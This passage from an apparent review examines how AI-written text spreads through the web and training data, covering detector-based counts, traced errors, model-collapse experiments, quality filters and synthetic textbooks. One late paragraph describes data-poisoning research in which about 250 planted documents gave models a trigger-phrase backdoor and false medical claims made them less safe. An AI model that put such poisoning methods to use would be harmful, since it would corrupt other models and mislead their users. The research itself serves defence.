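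The teaching comparison gives some support to the view that sameness can come with accuracy. Before measuring variety, Tan and colleagues had AI judges check every text, with a further review where the judges disagreed. 88.6% of the teachers' comments passed as accurate, as did virtually all of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The true gap is probably smaller, because the judges sometimes rejected legitimate remarks, such as brief personal praise, that teachers make more often than models do. Two of the three judges also came from the same companies as these two models and may have missed errors that the models tend to make. Still, the researchers found that some of the rejected human comments were faulty, including one that just said "same comment as earlier".

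### Effects on learners

None of these studies shows that homogenized teaching material narrows how learners think. The comparisons of problems, proofs and claims measured only texts, and the essay study involved no students.

The closest evidence concerns people who write with AI. Inoshita and colleagues cite an experiment in which essays written with a model were more alike than essays people wrote alone. In another experiment, each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas, but the ideas were more similar across the group. People in both experiments had the model's help while they worked, so the similarity may come from what the model supplied. Neither experiment shows whether people would still write or think more alike after they stopped using it.

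## AI text in published writing, and mistakes traced through it

An error can reach a later model only through text that a developer can collect or a search engine can find. Several teams have measured how much of that text AI now writes, and others have traced individual mistakes from one page to another.

### Counts of AI text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the broadest count in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

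In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors, but found signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English pages at 33%, well above other languages, so the gap between the two studies is wider than it first looks.

Both figures cover the whole archive, including many pages older than ChatGPT, so the shares among new pages are higher. More than a third of the pages that Bestvater and colleagues could date to after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had signs of AI authorship. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a similar figure for new websites in the Internet Archive. The marketing firm Graphite found an even higher share among articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human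 writers online* (2026). Graphite sampled 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl.

| Text counted | Date | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, all languages | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| All English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | over a third |
| New English websites | mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
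| New English articles and listicles | early 2025 to March 2026 | Surfer (in Graphite's 2025 round) | about half |

The samples of new pages are less representative than the others. Pew Research Center, where Bestvater's team works, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date and that these are not a random subset. Graphite included only articles and lists of at least 100 words.

Graphite's share has hardly moved since early 2025, while the share across all pages has grown faster than before. These findings are compatible. Suppose that 10% of all pages contain AI text, that new pages replace a fifth of the total each year, and that half of the new pages contain AI text. After a year the share across all pages is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and after two years it is about 24%. This share can keep rising for years even if the share among new pages stays constant.

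Some predictions were much too high, judging by all of these counts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) mentions a 2022 Europol report that estimated AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

An AI detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. It misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Suppose the true share of AI pages is p. The detector flags a fraction S of those pages (its sensitivity) and a fraction F of the human pages (its false positive rate). The share it flags is then f = pS + (1 − p)F, which gives

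p = (f − F)/(S − F).

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages and flags 20% of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 20% when the false positive rate is 2%, but only 12.5% when it is 10%. Most pages are human-written, so even a small error rate on them produces many false flags.

An AI-text detector's false-positive rate on test texts may not hold on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. Then they ran it on pages archived before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Nearly all of these flags must have been mistakes, because a stronger detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages. The researchers suspect that website templates triggered the false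 flags.

The corrected share for mixed-language pages was about 20% in August 2026. At that share, if the detector catches 72.5% of AI text, as it did on some of the English tests, and wrongly flags 28.5% of human-written pages, it would flag 37% of the mixed-language pages, and most of those would be human-written.

In other languages, the larger problem is that detectors miss AI text. Open Pangram caught only 36% of it in the one multilingual test, and Visokay and colleagues used that figure to estimate that 17% of pages without English contain AI text. If the detector catches half, the estimate would fall to about 12%. The test covered few of the web's languages and used AI text from 2023 models, so the detector may well do better or worse on current pages.

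The English estimate has a weakness too, because it depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues combined it with a second detector, Binoculars, which works differently and should have served as an independent check. But on web pages, Binoculars flagged AI text hardly more often than human text. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore probably too narrow.

Detector errors don't explain why one team found AI text on 10% of English pages and the other found it on 33%. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their figure for these errors, but their detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and early 2022. With F = 1% and S = 72%, the formula raises their 10% to 13%.

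More likely, the teams used different standards for what counts as AI text. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that AI had written or "substantially edited", whereas Visokay and colleagues counted any AI-edited text. Their different false positive rates also suggest that Bestvater's team used a stricter setting. If so, AI has written or heavily revised perhaps an eighth of English pages and done at least some editing on about a third.

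The share of AI text on the web is a poor measure of how much fresh text remains, meaning text by people who found something out for themselves. A teacher who learns by trial and error how to explain fractions, then has a model tidy the grammar, still adds fresh text. A person who rewords three other websites adds none, although a detector would correctly classify the result as human-written. Counts of AI text also don't show how many of the pages contain errors.

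### Universities, newspapers and research papers

AI text is less common on some of the pages that readers trust most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 6.1% of .edu pages, which belong mainly to American colleges and universities, and on 5.8% of .gov pages, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. The .edu figure is somewhat reassuring about university pages, but sites where teachers share or sell worksheets often have .com addresses. Common Crawl also can't reach pages behind a login, so it misses lessons inside most learning platforms.

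AI text is also rarer on pages that many other sites link to. In August 2026, it appeared on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least central domains, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect a smaller share of AI text than 24%, and so would a search engine that ranks them higher.

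Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, published in summer 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set AI detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged just over 5% of English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024.

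A different method works for research papers: counting words that chatbots overuse. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* describes an early search for words such as "intricate" and "meticulous", which put the number of AI-assisted papers at 60,000, or slightly over 1%. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated a much higher share in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, with AI helping to write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

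The method compares the share of abstracts that contain a given word, p, with the share predicted by the trend before ChatGPT, q. If p is larger, AI has probably changed at least p − q of the abstracts. The true figure could be far higher, because the method misses every abstract that AI edited without adding any of the tracked words.

The method may also get worse as models change. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that AI uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words during 2023 but was still 26 at the start of 2026. Over those last two years, the share of .com pages that Open Pangram flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models have probably stopped using some of these words and phrases, and human editors may have learned to delete them.

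None of these counts covers self-published textbooks. Common Crawl usually cannot collect the text of books sold online, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many self-published textbooks AI has written. Evidence about them comes from individual books that somebody happened to check.

### AI's favourite words in speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have absorbed a model's language, because writing may only contain pasted AI text. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. After ChatGPT came out, speakers used its favoured words more often than expected from the earlier trend.

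Speakers can read out talks that ChatGPT wrote, so for *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. This difference makes it less likely that the increase simply reflects a change in what people discussed.

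The spread of words from AI text is only weak evidence that beliefs spread the same way. "Delve" contains no factual claim, and a person can pick it up from an AI summary they disagree with or from a colleague who has never used a chatbot. Technology podcasts also attract guests who use AI more than most people do. The word counts combine thousands of speakers, so they can't show who learned what from where.

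Vocabulary counts can also miss false beliefs that people learned from AI text, and this problem is at least as serious. A student in the Munich statistics course who came away thinking that a regression coefficient gave the effect of each additional child would probably explain this in their own words. To trace beliefs through speech, researchers would need to find a specific falsehood that is common in a model's output but that people rarely invent, and look for it in recordings from before and after the model's release.

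### Fewer public questions and answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. It is a good source of new text because an answer often comes from someone who had the same problem and worked out how to fix it. Other readers test the answer and point out mistakes.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Because the site might have declined anyway, they compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Posts written after the release received about the same votes as earlier ones, which suggests that the site lost good posts as well as trivial ones.

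Knowledge didn't necessarily fall by a quarter when posts did. The people who left may have found the same fixes with a chatbot, and a coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message can discover a fix that nobody has written down. But these discoveries mostly stay in private chats and company code, where other programmers and rival developers can't see them, and public corrections become rarer too.

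This evidence is about programming, where learners can test an answer by running the code. A decline in homework forums or teachers' discussion groups might do more damage, because learners have no similarly quick way to detect a false date or a misleading account of photosynthesis.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small things. "Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist, but Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, counted 22 papers that mention it.

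The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably began with a bad scan. A 1959 article has "vegetative" in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and the software that digitised it read straight across. Anyone can check this against the page. Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase's appearance in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 to a separate accident, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. This explanation fits well, but it is an inference about how the mistake happened.

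To test whether models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The researchers concluded from what is known about each model's training data that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

That route is plausible, since scanning errors had entered training data long before ChatGPT. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Google's collection of patents was the largest single source in C4, a widely used training corpus. Many of those patents were scans of paper documents, and software then translated some of the older ones into English.

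The least certain step is from the models to the new papers. The test used passages from the articles where the error began, so the models may have memorised those articles. The test doesn't show that a model would produce the phrase when someone asks for help with a new paper.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, may also explain the spread. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes the phrase as a sign of their work. The first paper to attract suspicion matched a Farsi advertisement offering places on its list of authors. A Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released on the last day of that month, so ChatGPT can't have written that paper. GPT-3 could have, but so could a fraudster who copied the words from an earlier fake.

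Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who exposes research fraud, suggested that a model picked up the phrase and a network of fraudsters then copied the model's text from paper to paper. Most of the papers he found had authors from Iran, which fits both copying within a network and the missing dot in Farsi.

The scan, the papers and the models' ability to complete the phrase are all documented, but nobody has shown that a model put the phrase into any particular paper. The documented case also doesn't involve any lessons or learners.

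The phrase is nonsense, but correcting it took a long time. Elsevier, which had published it in a paper about cellulose from bacteria, first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and only later issued a correction. Snoswell and colleagues point out that if developers deleted every page containing the phrase from their training data, they would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

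### Machine-translated Wikipedias and books for learners

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but in two decades only one or two of them contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close it. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, this was because most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic at university level, had to find and delete this material alone.

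Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, published by MIT Technology Review in September 2025, reports the same problem in other small languages. It also describes faulty AI-written books sold to people who want to learn these languages. This case is closer to classroom teaching than the other two, because beginners using the books cannot tell a real word from an invented one.

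In the suspected loop, faulty translations enter Wikipedia, Wikipedia enters training data, and models trained on that data write worse translations and bad textbooks. The first step and the bad textbooks are documented. The best evidence for the second step comes from another language.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a training corpus that covers 101 languages. At least 29.8% of the documents appear to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% are actually in Hebrew. The researchers found the translations by looking for web addresses that seemed to belong to sites with automatically generated versions in many languages. This method finds bulk translation of websites in general, so it doesn't show how much of the translated text came from Wikipedia.

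The 42,765 machine-translated documents make up nearly a third of the Yiddish corpus, and a model has little else to learn Yiddish from. An English corpus has hundreds of millions of pages, so the same number of bad ones would be a tiny fraction of it. Each false page therefore probably leads to more new copies in Yiddish than it would in English.

Nobody has connected an error in one of the books to an error in one of the articles. A model trained on very little Greenlandic will invent word endings even if all its training text is correct, so an error in a book need not come from an article. Showing a connection would take an invented word that appeared first in a Wikipedia article, and then in the output of models trained after the article appeared but not of models trained before it. The article would then be the likely source.

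How much harm the books did is also unknown, because no studies have looked at what their buyers learned. Some buyers may have given up early, and others may have met a fluent speaker who corrected them. Learners of a language with few speakers and even fewer teachers are less likely to get that correction than learners of Spanish.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by AI, on 27 October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that much of it derives from Wikipedia articles. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted or class as generally unreliable.

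Within months, other companies' chatbots were using Elon Musk's Grokipedia. *The Guardian* asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the chatbot cited Grokipedia nine times. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* says the questions covered the salaries of an Iranian paramilitary force and the biography of the British historian Richard Evans. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* adds a claim about the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content had also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

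In this case the chatbot cites the page it used, so the path from one AI's text to another AI's answer is documented and researchers don't have to guess what was in a training corpus. *The Guardian* also reported that ChatGPT repeated some information about Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which someone has observed a claim the newspaper considers false pass from an AI-written reference work to a reader.

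The journalists found nine citations in a dozen or so questions, but they asked about obscure and disputed subjects, where a search engine has few pages to offer, so this is not a general rate. A much larger count gives a better idea of the scale, although it comes from a public relations site. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) quotes figures from the marketing data company Ahrefs, which found 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1.

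Citing Grokipedia can also be harmless. Adair judged in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (November 2026) that the site has many errors but that its AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. A chatbot that cites it for one of those details may be giving a correct answer that Wikipedia lacks. And because Grokipedia took so much from Wikipedia, some of its errors will be human ones. Before blaming AI for a particular error, one would have to check whether it was already in the Wikipedia article.

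Retrieval passes on corrections quickly only if someone updates the page. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (Masnick, 2026) reports the website Lawfare's finding that Grokipedia had stopped accepting edits in April 2026. Readers had suggested adding SpaceX's stock market launch of 12 June to the company's page, and their requests were still waiting. The site had 5.9 million pages at the time. It has since resumed updates, according to *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (Монахова). But for several months, a chatbot that relied on it would have repeated mistakes that readers had already reported.

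### Looking for a case that began in a classroom

No published case seems to trace an AI-written error from a lesson, through a pupil, into a later model. The closest parallel is the toaster hoax, which began in a university lecture but involved no language model. The absence of such a case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most lessons and almost all pupils' work stay out of public archives, and a chatbot tutor's replies stay in private accounts. By the time a former pupil writes something that reaches a training corpus, everyone may have forgotten where the idea came from.

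Investigators found "vegetative electron microscopy" because they could search for three words that make no sense together. Most errors leave no such phrase to search for. If investigators trace one in a hundred of the errors that spread, three cases would suggest about 300 in total; at one in a million, they would suggest about three million. The counts and cases give no evidence of which rate is closer, so they can't be used to estimate how often untraced errors spread.

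None of the three cases required a learner to believe anything, either. The buyer of a fake paper may never have read the methods section. People who could not read Greenlandic posted machine translations into it, and ChatGPT took Grokipedia's claims directly from the page. In the formula for how errors spread, all three are examples of *d*, the copies that go online by themselves. The experiments with learners concern *a*, the share who believe an error. So far, no traced case has connected a learner's false belief to anything a later model wrote.

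## Experiments that train models on model-written text

In a training experiment, researchers can show where a model learned an error because they choose every text it receives. They can seldom do this when they trace an error through the web. The usual experiment starts with a model trained on human text. That model writes a new corpus, a second model learns from this corpus and writes another, and so on. Such a series is called a lineage, and each model after the first learns at least partly from text that the previous one wrote.

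### Replacing old text and keeping it

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse when each is trained on the previous one's output. They lose rare content first, and eventually their text no longer resembles the original. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, illustrate the cause with a die. Someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls, so it can never land on 2 again. The chance that ten rolls miss at least one face is about 73%. A date or a way of explaining fractions that a model rarely writes can drop out of the next training corpus in the same way.

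The decline is worst when each new corpus replaces the old one. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it, the models no longer collapsed. The arithmetic is easy to follow in linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy data and then generates noisy data for the next. If new data replace the old, each generation adds as much error as the first, so the tenth model has ten times the first one's error. If the data accumulate, generation i's data make up 1/i of the total and add 1/i² as much error as the first generation's. The tenth model then has 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, times the first one's error, and no later model exceeds 1.65 times. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis on similarly simple models, proves that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or stay in use.

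Developers are closer to the second case, because archives of the web from before ChatGPT still exist. But those archives contain nothing about later events, and they preserve the mistakes people had already made, including the fox terrier error.

### What counts as collapse

In a 2026 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and others argue that researchers use several definitions of model collapse, along with unrealistic assumptions, and that this distracts from real threats. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained simple word-counting models for 12 generations on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When 30% of each new corpus was fresh text from the book, the corpus kept 75% of its rarer words and the decline stopped there. This is collapse if the term means losing rare content, but not if it means getting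 steadily worse until the model is useless.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition and still be better than its predecessor if the predecessor was trained on much less text.

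The loss of rare content seems the most useful definition for teaching material. People would soon stop using a model that wrote gibberish, but they could go on learning for years from one that had lost every proof about primes except Euclid's.

### Models that learn from one another

Most experiments follow successive generations of one model, but a web corpus contains text from many models. Wu and colleagues drew a system of many models as a network, with an arrow from each source of text to each model trained on it, and worked out which models collapse.

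If model A learns from human text and model B learns only from A's output, neither collapses, because human knowledge reaches B through A. Model C collapses because it learns only from its own output. Model D learns from both human text and C's output, and it also collapses, because it keeps learning from C's errors, which grow without limit. A model can learn partly from its own output without collapsing, provided that reliable data also reach it and that it has no source like C.

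Nearly every commercial model learns from some human text, so this result is a reason to doubt that they will all decline together. But the proof covers only linear regression and related statistical methods, and it assumes that every model is trained to estimate the same unchanging truth. The experiments used simulated data and standard sets of small images. Even an error that stays within limits can be large enough to matter to a pupil.

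### The share of facts a lineage keeps

Le's paper drops the assumption that the truth never changes. It treats a lineage as a chain of copies and asks what share of facts each model gets right. Three quantities decide the answer:

- φ is the chance that fresh text supplies the fact to the next model.
- σ is the chance that synthetic text, meaning text the previous model wrote, passes on a fact that the previous model knew.
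- u is the chance that the fact changes between one generation and the next.

Let q be the share of facts that one model has right. The next model has a fact right if fresh text supplies it, which happens with probability φ. Otherwise, with probability 1 − φ, it depends on the copy, and three things must all go well: the previous model knew the fact (q), its text passed the fact on (σ), and the fact is still true (1 − u). So

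next q = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q.

The share stops changing when the next q equals the present one. Calling that value q* and collecting the terms gives

q* = φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

With invented values of φ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8, and facts that never change, q* is 0.4/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.77. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, q* is about 0.70. Without fresh text, q* is zero unless the copies are perfect and the facts never change.

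Missing facts are either lost entirely or replaced by outdated answers. When u = 0, the lineage has only the first problem, having lost 23% of the facts. When u = 0.1, it still loses that 23%, and Le's companion formula for outdated answers gives another 6.5%, which accounts for the whole drop from 0.77 to 0.70. For that 6.5%, the model has an answer that used to be true. A pupil is more likely to notice a vague reply than a definite one that is ten years old.

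φ is larger than the share of the corpus that is fresh. In the experiment with Darwin's book, the fresh part of a corpus with 30% fresh text contained 40% of the rarer words by itself. For a fact that people mention constantly, φ will be close to 1 even if most of the corpus is synthetic. For an obscure fact it may be near zero.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long an error lasts if a model invents it once and fresh text always has the right answer. The error survives a generation only if fresh text doesn't cover the point and the copy passes it on, which has a probability of (1 − φ)σ. With the values above, this is 0.48, so only about 2.5% of such errors remain after five generations. For a subject where φ is 0.05, the probability is 0.76 and about 25% remain. Errors should therefore last longest where few people write from their own knowledge, as with the Greenlandic Wikipedia.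 They last longer than this estimate if people repeat them in their own writing, because that writing reintroduces them.

### Two thousand people who move house

To test the formula, Le invented 2,000 people and gave each a home in one of 50 cities. Short texts in 16 different wordings stated where each person lived. In each corpus, 200 people appeared hundreds of times, 800 a few times, and 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a probability that Le set. The names were made up, so a model could not already know the answers.

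The lineages used OPT-125m, an early language model with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each generation started from the original OPT-125m in "restart" lineages and from the previous generation's model in "inherit" lineages. The table gives the results for corpora with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. For comparison, it includes a lineage trained only on fresh text.

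| People who move each generation | Restart: right | Restart: outdated | Inherit: right | Inherit: outdated | Only fresh text: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moved, the inheriting models did much better than the restarting ones, because each added what it read to what it already knew. When people moved often, the inheriting models still gave more right answers, but they also gave far more outdated ones, naming cities that people had left. Companies seldom publish how much of an old model they carry over into a new one, so it is unclear which design is closer to commercial practice.

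The formula predicted results well where it applied. Le measured φ and σ with no one moving, then used them to predict the results for each rate of moving. For the middle group of people in restart lineages, the predicted accuracy was off by 2.3 percentage points on average. For the least-known people, the predicted share of outdated answers was off by 2.5 points, which is less impressive because such answers were uncommon. Le could not use the formula for the best-known people, because the models forgot too little about them to distinguish φ from σ. The formula also fitted the inherit lineages poorly, because new facts overwrote old ones inside the model.

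Changing the text without changing the facts did much less harm. Le also trained lineages on abstracts of language research from 2023 to 2026, replacing the human source with newer abstracts at each step. This hardly affected how well the models predicted the current abstracts. New papers introduce new terms, but they rarely make the old sentences false. This suggests that staleness matters little for a lesson on fractions but more for one that gives the number of Saturn's known moons.

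All of these models were tiny. OPT-125m has less than a thousandth of the parameters of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Le could run a lineage of the fact experiment in about three minutes on one consumer graphics card. The facts were also independent of one another. A large model trained on where someone works, votes and sends their children to school might detect that an old address is inconsistent with those facts. The direction of the effects Le found may carry over to large models, but the percentages almost certainly don't.

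### Filters that prefer typical text

Developers usually filter the text they collect before training on it. Le tested whether filtering helps by having models write twice as much text as they needed and keeping half. In one OPT-125m lineage, Le kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the corpus retained 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The models' own writing also became much more repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

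Rare words make a passage less probable, so a filter for probable text removes them first, and more are lost each time the filter is applied to a new generation. In the word-counting models, two filters that favoured text resembling human writing were just as damaging. They left 2% and 3% of the rarer words in the lineage that began with Darwin's book, while keeping a random half of the text left 20%. A filter that favoured rare words left 56%, but it also kept garbled sentences, which made the models worse at predicting human text.

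These lineages had no fresh text, so the filters could not pick out good human writing from a mixed corpus, which is their usual use. Le also mentions two studies with more encouraging results. In one, using an AI-writing detector to select text prevented collapse. In the other, which mixed human and synthetic text, selecting for similarity to human text had little effect.

Le expects better results from filters that check whether statements are true, for example by running a program or comparing a claim with a reliable source, though the paper did not test one. In school materials, a filter for typical text would probably keep the worked solution that divides x² = 3x by x, because it looks like thousands of other solutions. A filter that substituted x = 0 into the equation would reject the solution for omitting a valid answer.

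### Text that looks like a lesson

Some filters may give teaching material an advantage over other pages. The best-known one produced FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024. Its researchers had the language model Llama 3 score about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in teaching school pupils. They trained a small program to imitate these scores, ran it on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on the selected text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the unfiltered text.

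The scoring instructions covered relevance to school subjects, coherence and clarity. A lesson can have all three and still contain an error that is hard to notice. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the filter keeps 9% of all text but 60% of the text on worksheet sites. Worksheets would then make up nearly seven times as large a share of the corpus as they did of the web, and the share of text containing their mistakes would grow by the same factor. Any filter that works as intended will shift the mixture in this direction.

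Such a filter might also score AI-written lessons higher than human ones. Chatbots tend to write tidy explanations with headings and a direct answer, and the FineWeb-Edu program learned to imitate scores given by a model. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate web pages alongside articles that a model had written from its own answers. On a five-point scale, the model's articles scored 0.65 points higher for organisation, 0.74 higher for thoroughness and 1.23 higher for answering directly, but no higher for accuracy. The judge belonged to the same family as the model that wrote most of the articles, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style. The articles also answered the exact question, while the web pages often had some other purpose.

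A proper test would run the filter on AI-written and human-written lessons about the same topics, after specialists had matched them for accuracy. If the AI lessons passed more often, the filter would be increasing their share for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Textbooks written for models

Developers have also had models write textbooks to train other models. Microsoft's Phi series began in 2023 with a small programming model. Its training data included about a billion tokens of textbook passages and exercises written by GPT-3.5, along with filtered human-written code. The model solved about half the problems in a standard programming test, more than many much larger models did. Hugging Face's Cosmopedia (2024) is an open collection of some 25 billion tokens of textbooks, articles and stories, which Mistral's Mixtral model wrote in response to millions of different prompts.

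More recent corpora often contain rephrased web pages instead of textbooks written from scratch. A model rewrites a page more clearly or turns it into questions and answers. About 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, from late 2024, are synthetic.

These experiments create the shortest possible feedback loop, because AI-written teaching material goes straight into training without passing through a teacher or pupil. The success of the Phi models is strong evidence that synthetic text need not damage a model. Developers can choose subjects that the web explains badly and test programs before including them in the training data, which nobody does for an ordinary web page.

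Rephrasing can also multiply a page's errors. If a page contains the false claim that a regression coefficient gives the effect of each additional child, five rewritings can repeat it in different words. Software that removes duplicates may then keep all five because they share few phrases. Developers could reduce this risk by having a model check each page before rewriting it, but the check would miss errors that the model would also make.

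### How many copies an error needs

The weakest part of any estimate of the loop's strength is the number of false pages it takes to change a model's answer. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question by deliberately teaching algebra mistakes to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One mistake was to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5.

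A model taught only one such mistake began making it in problems where it didn't belong and got worse at solving problems correctly. Mixing in correct examples, even as 25% of the total, confined the mistake to the intended problems. Models taught ten mistakes together learned all of them and could still solve problems correctly when asked to. But 5 to 80 examples per mistake, about as many as a classroom might provide, were too few for the models to learn reliably.

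The models learned nothing from wrong final answers, however many they were trained on, unless the intermediate steps were included. AI tutors produce a great many worked solutions, which contain such steps. If ordinary training works similarly, a fluent worked solution with one invalid step is more dangerous to later models than a wrong entry in an answer key, which is fairly harmless.

This experiment doesn't give a threshold for the web, however. The researchers took finished models and trained them further on a narrow set of problems, whereas a web page is a tiny part of a huge and varied corpus. They also counted a mistake as learned only if the model reproduced it at least 90% of the time. A model that made the mistake 5% of the time wouldn't count as having learned it, but would still mislead many pupils.

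Research on sabotage suggests that a small number of planted documents can change what a model learns when nothing contradicts them. In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data in which gibberish followed an unusual trigger phrase. Models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to produce gibberish after the phrase from about 250 of these documents, even though the largest model had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. In another 2025 study, in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with false medical claims, and models trained on it produced more harmful medical statements.

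No other pages contradicted the 250 documents, because ordinary text doesn't cover what should follow a made-up trigger phrase. A false date for the French Revolution would conflict with hundreds of thousands of correct ones. Le cites earlier work which found that models learn facts in proportion to how often they encounter them, and the same probably holds for falsehoods. A few hundred bad worksheets could therefore affect what a model learns about a minor local battle but not a famous one. To find how many copies it takes, researchers could train otherwise identical models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a false claim, and vary the number of pages that state the truth.

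### Models that look up their own writing

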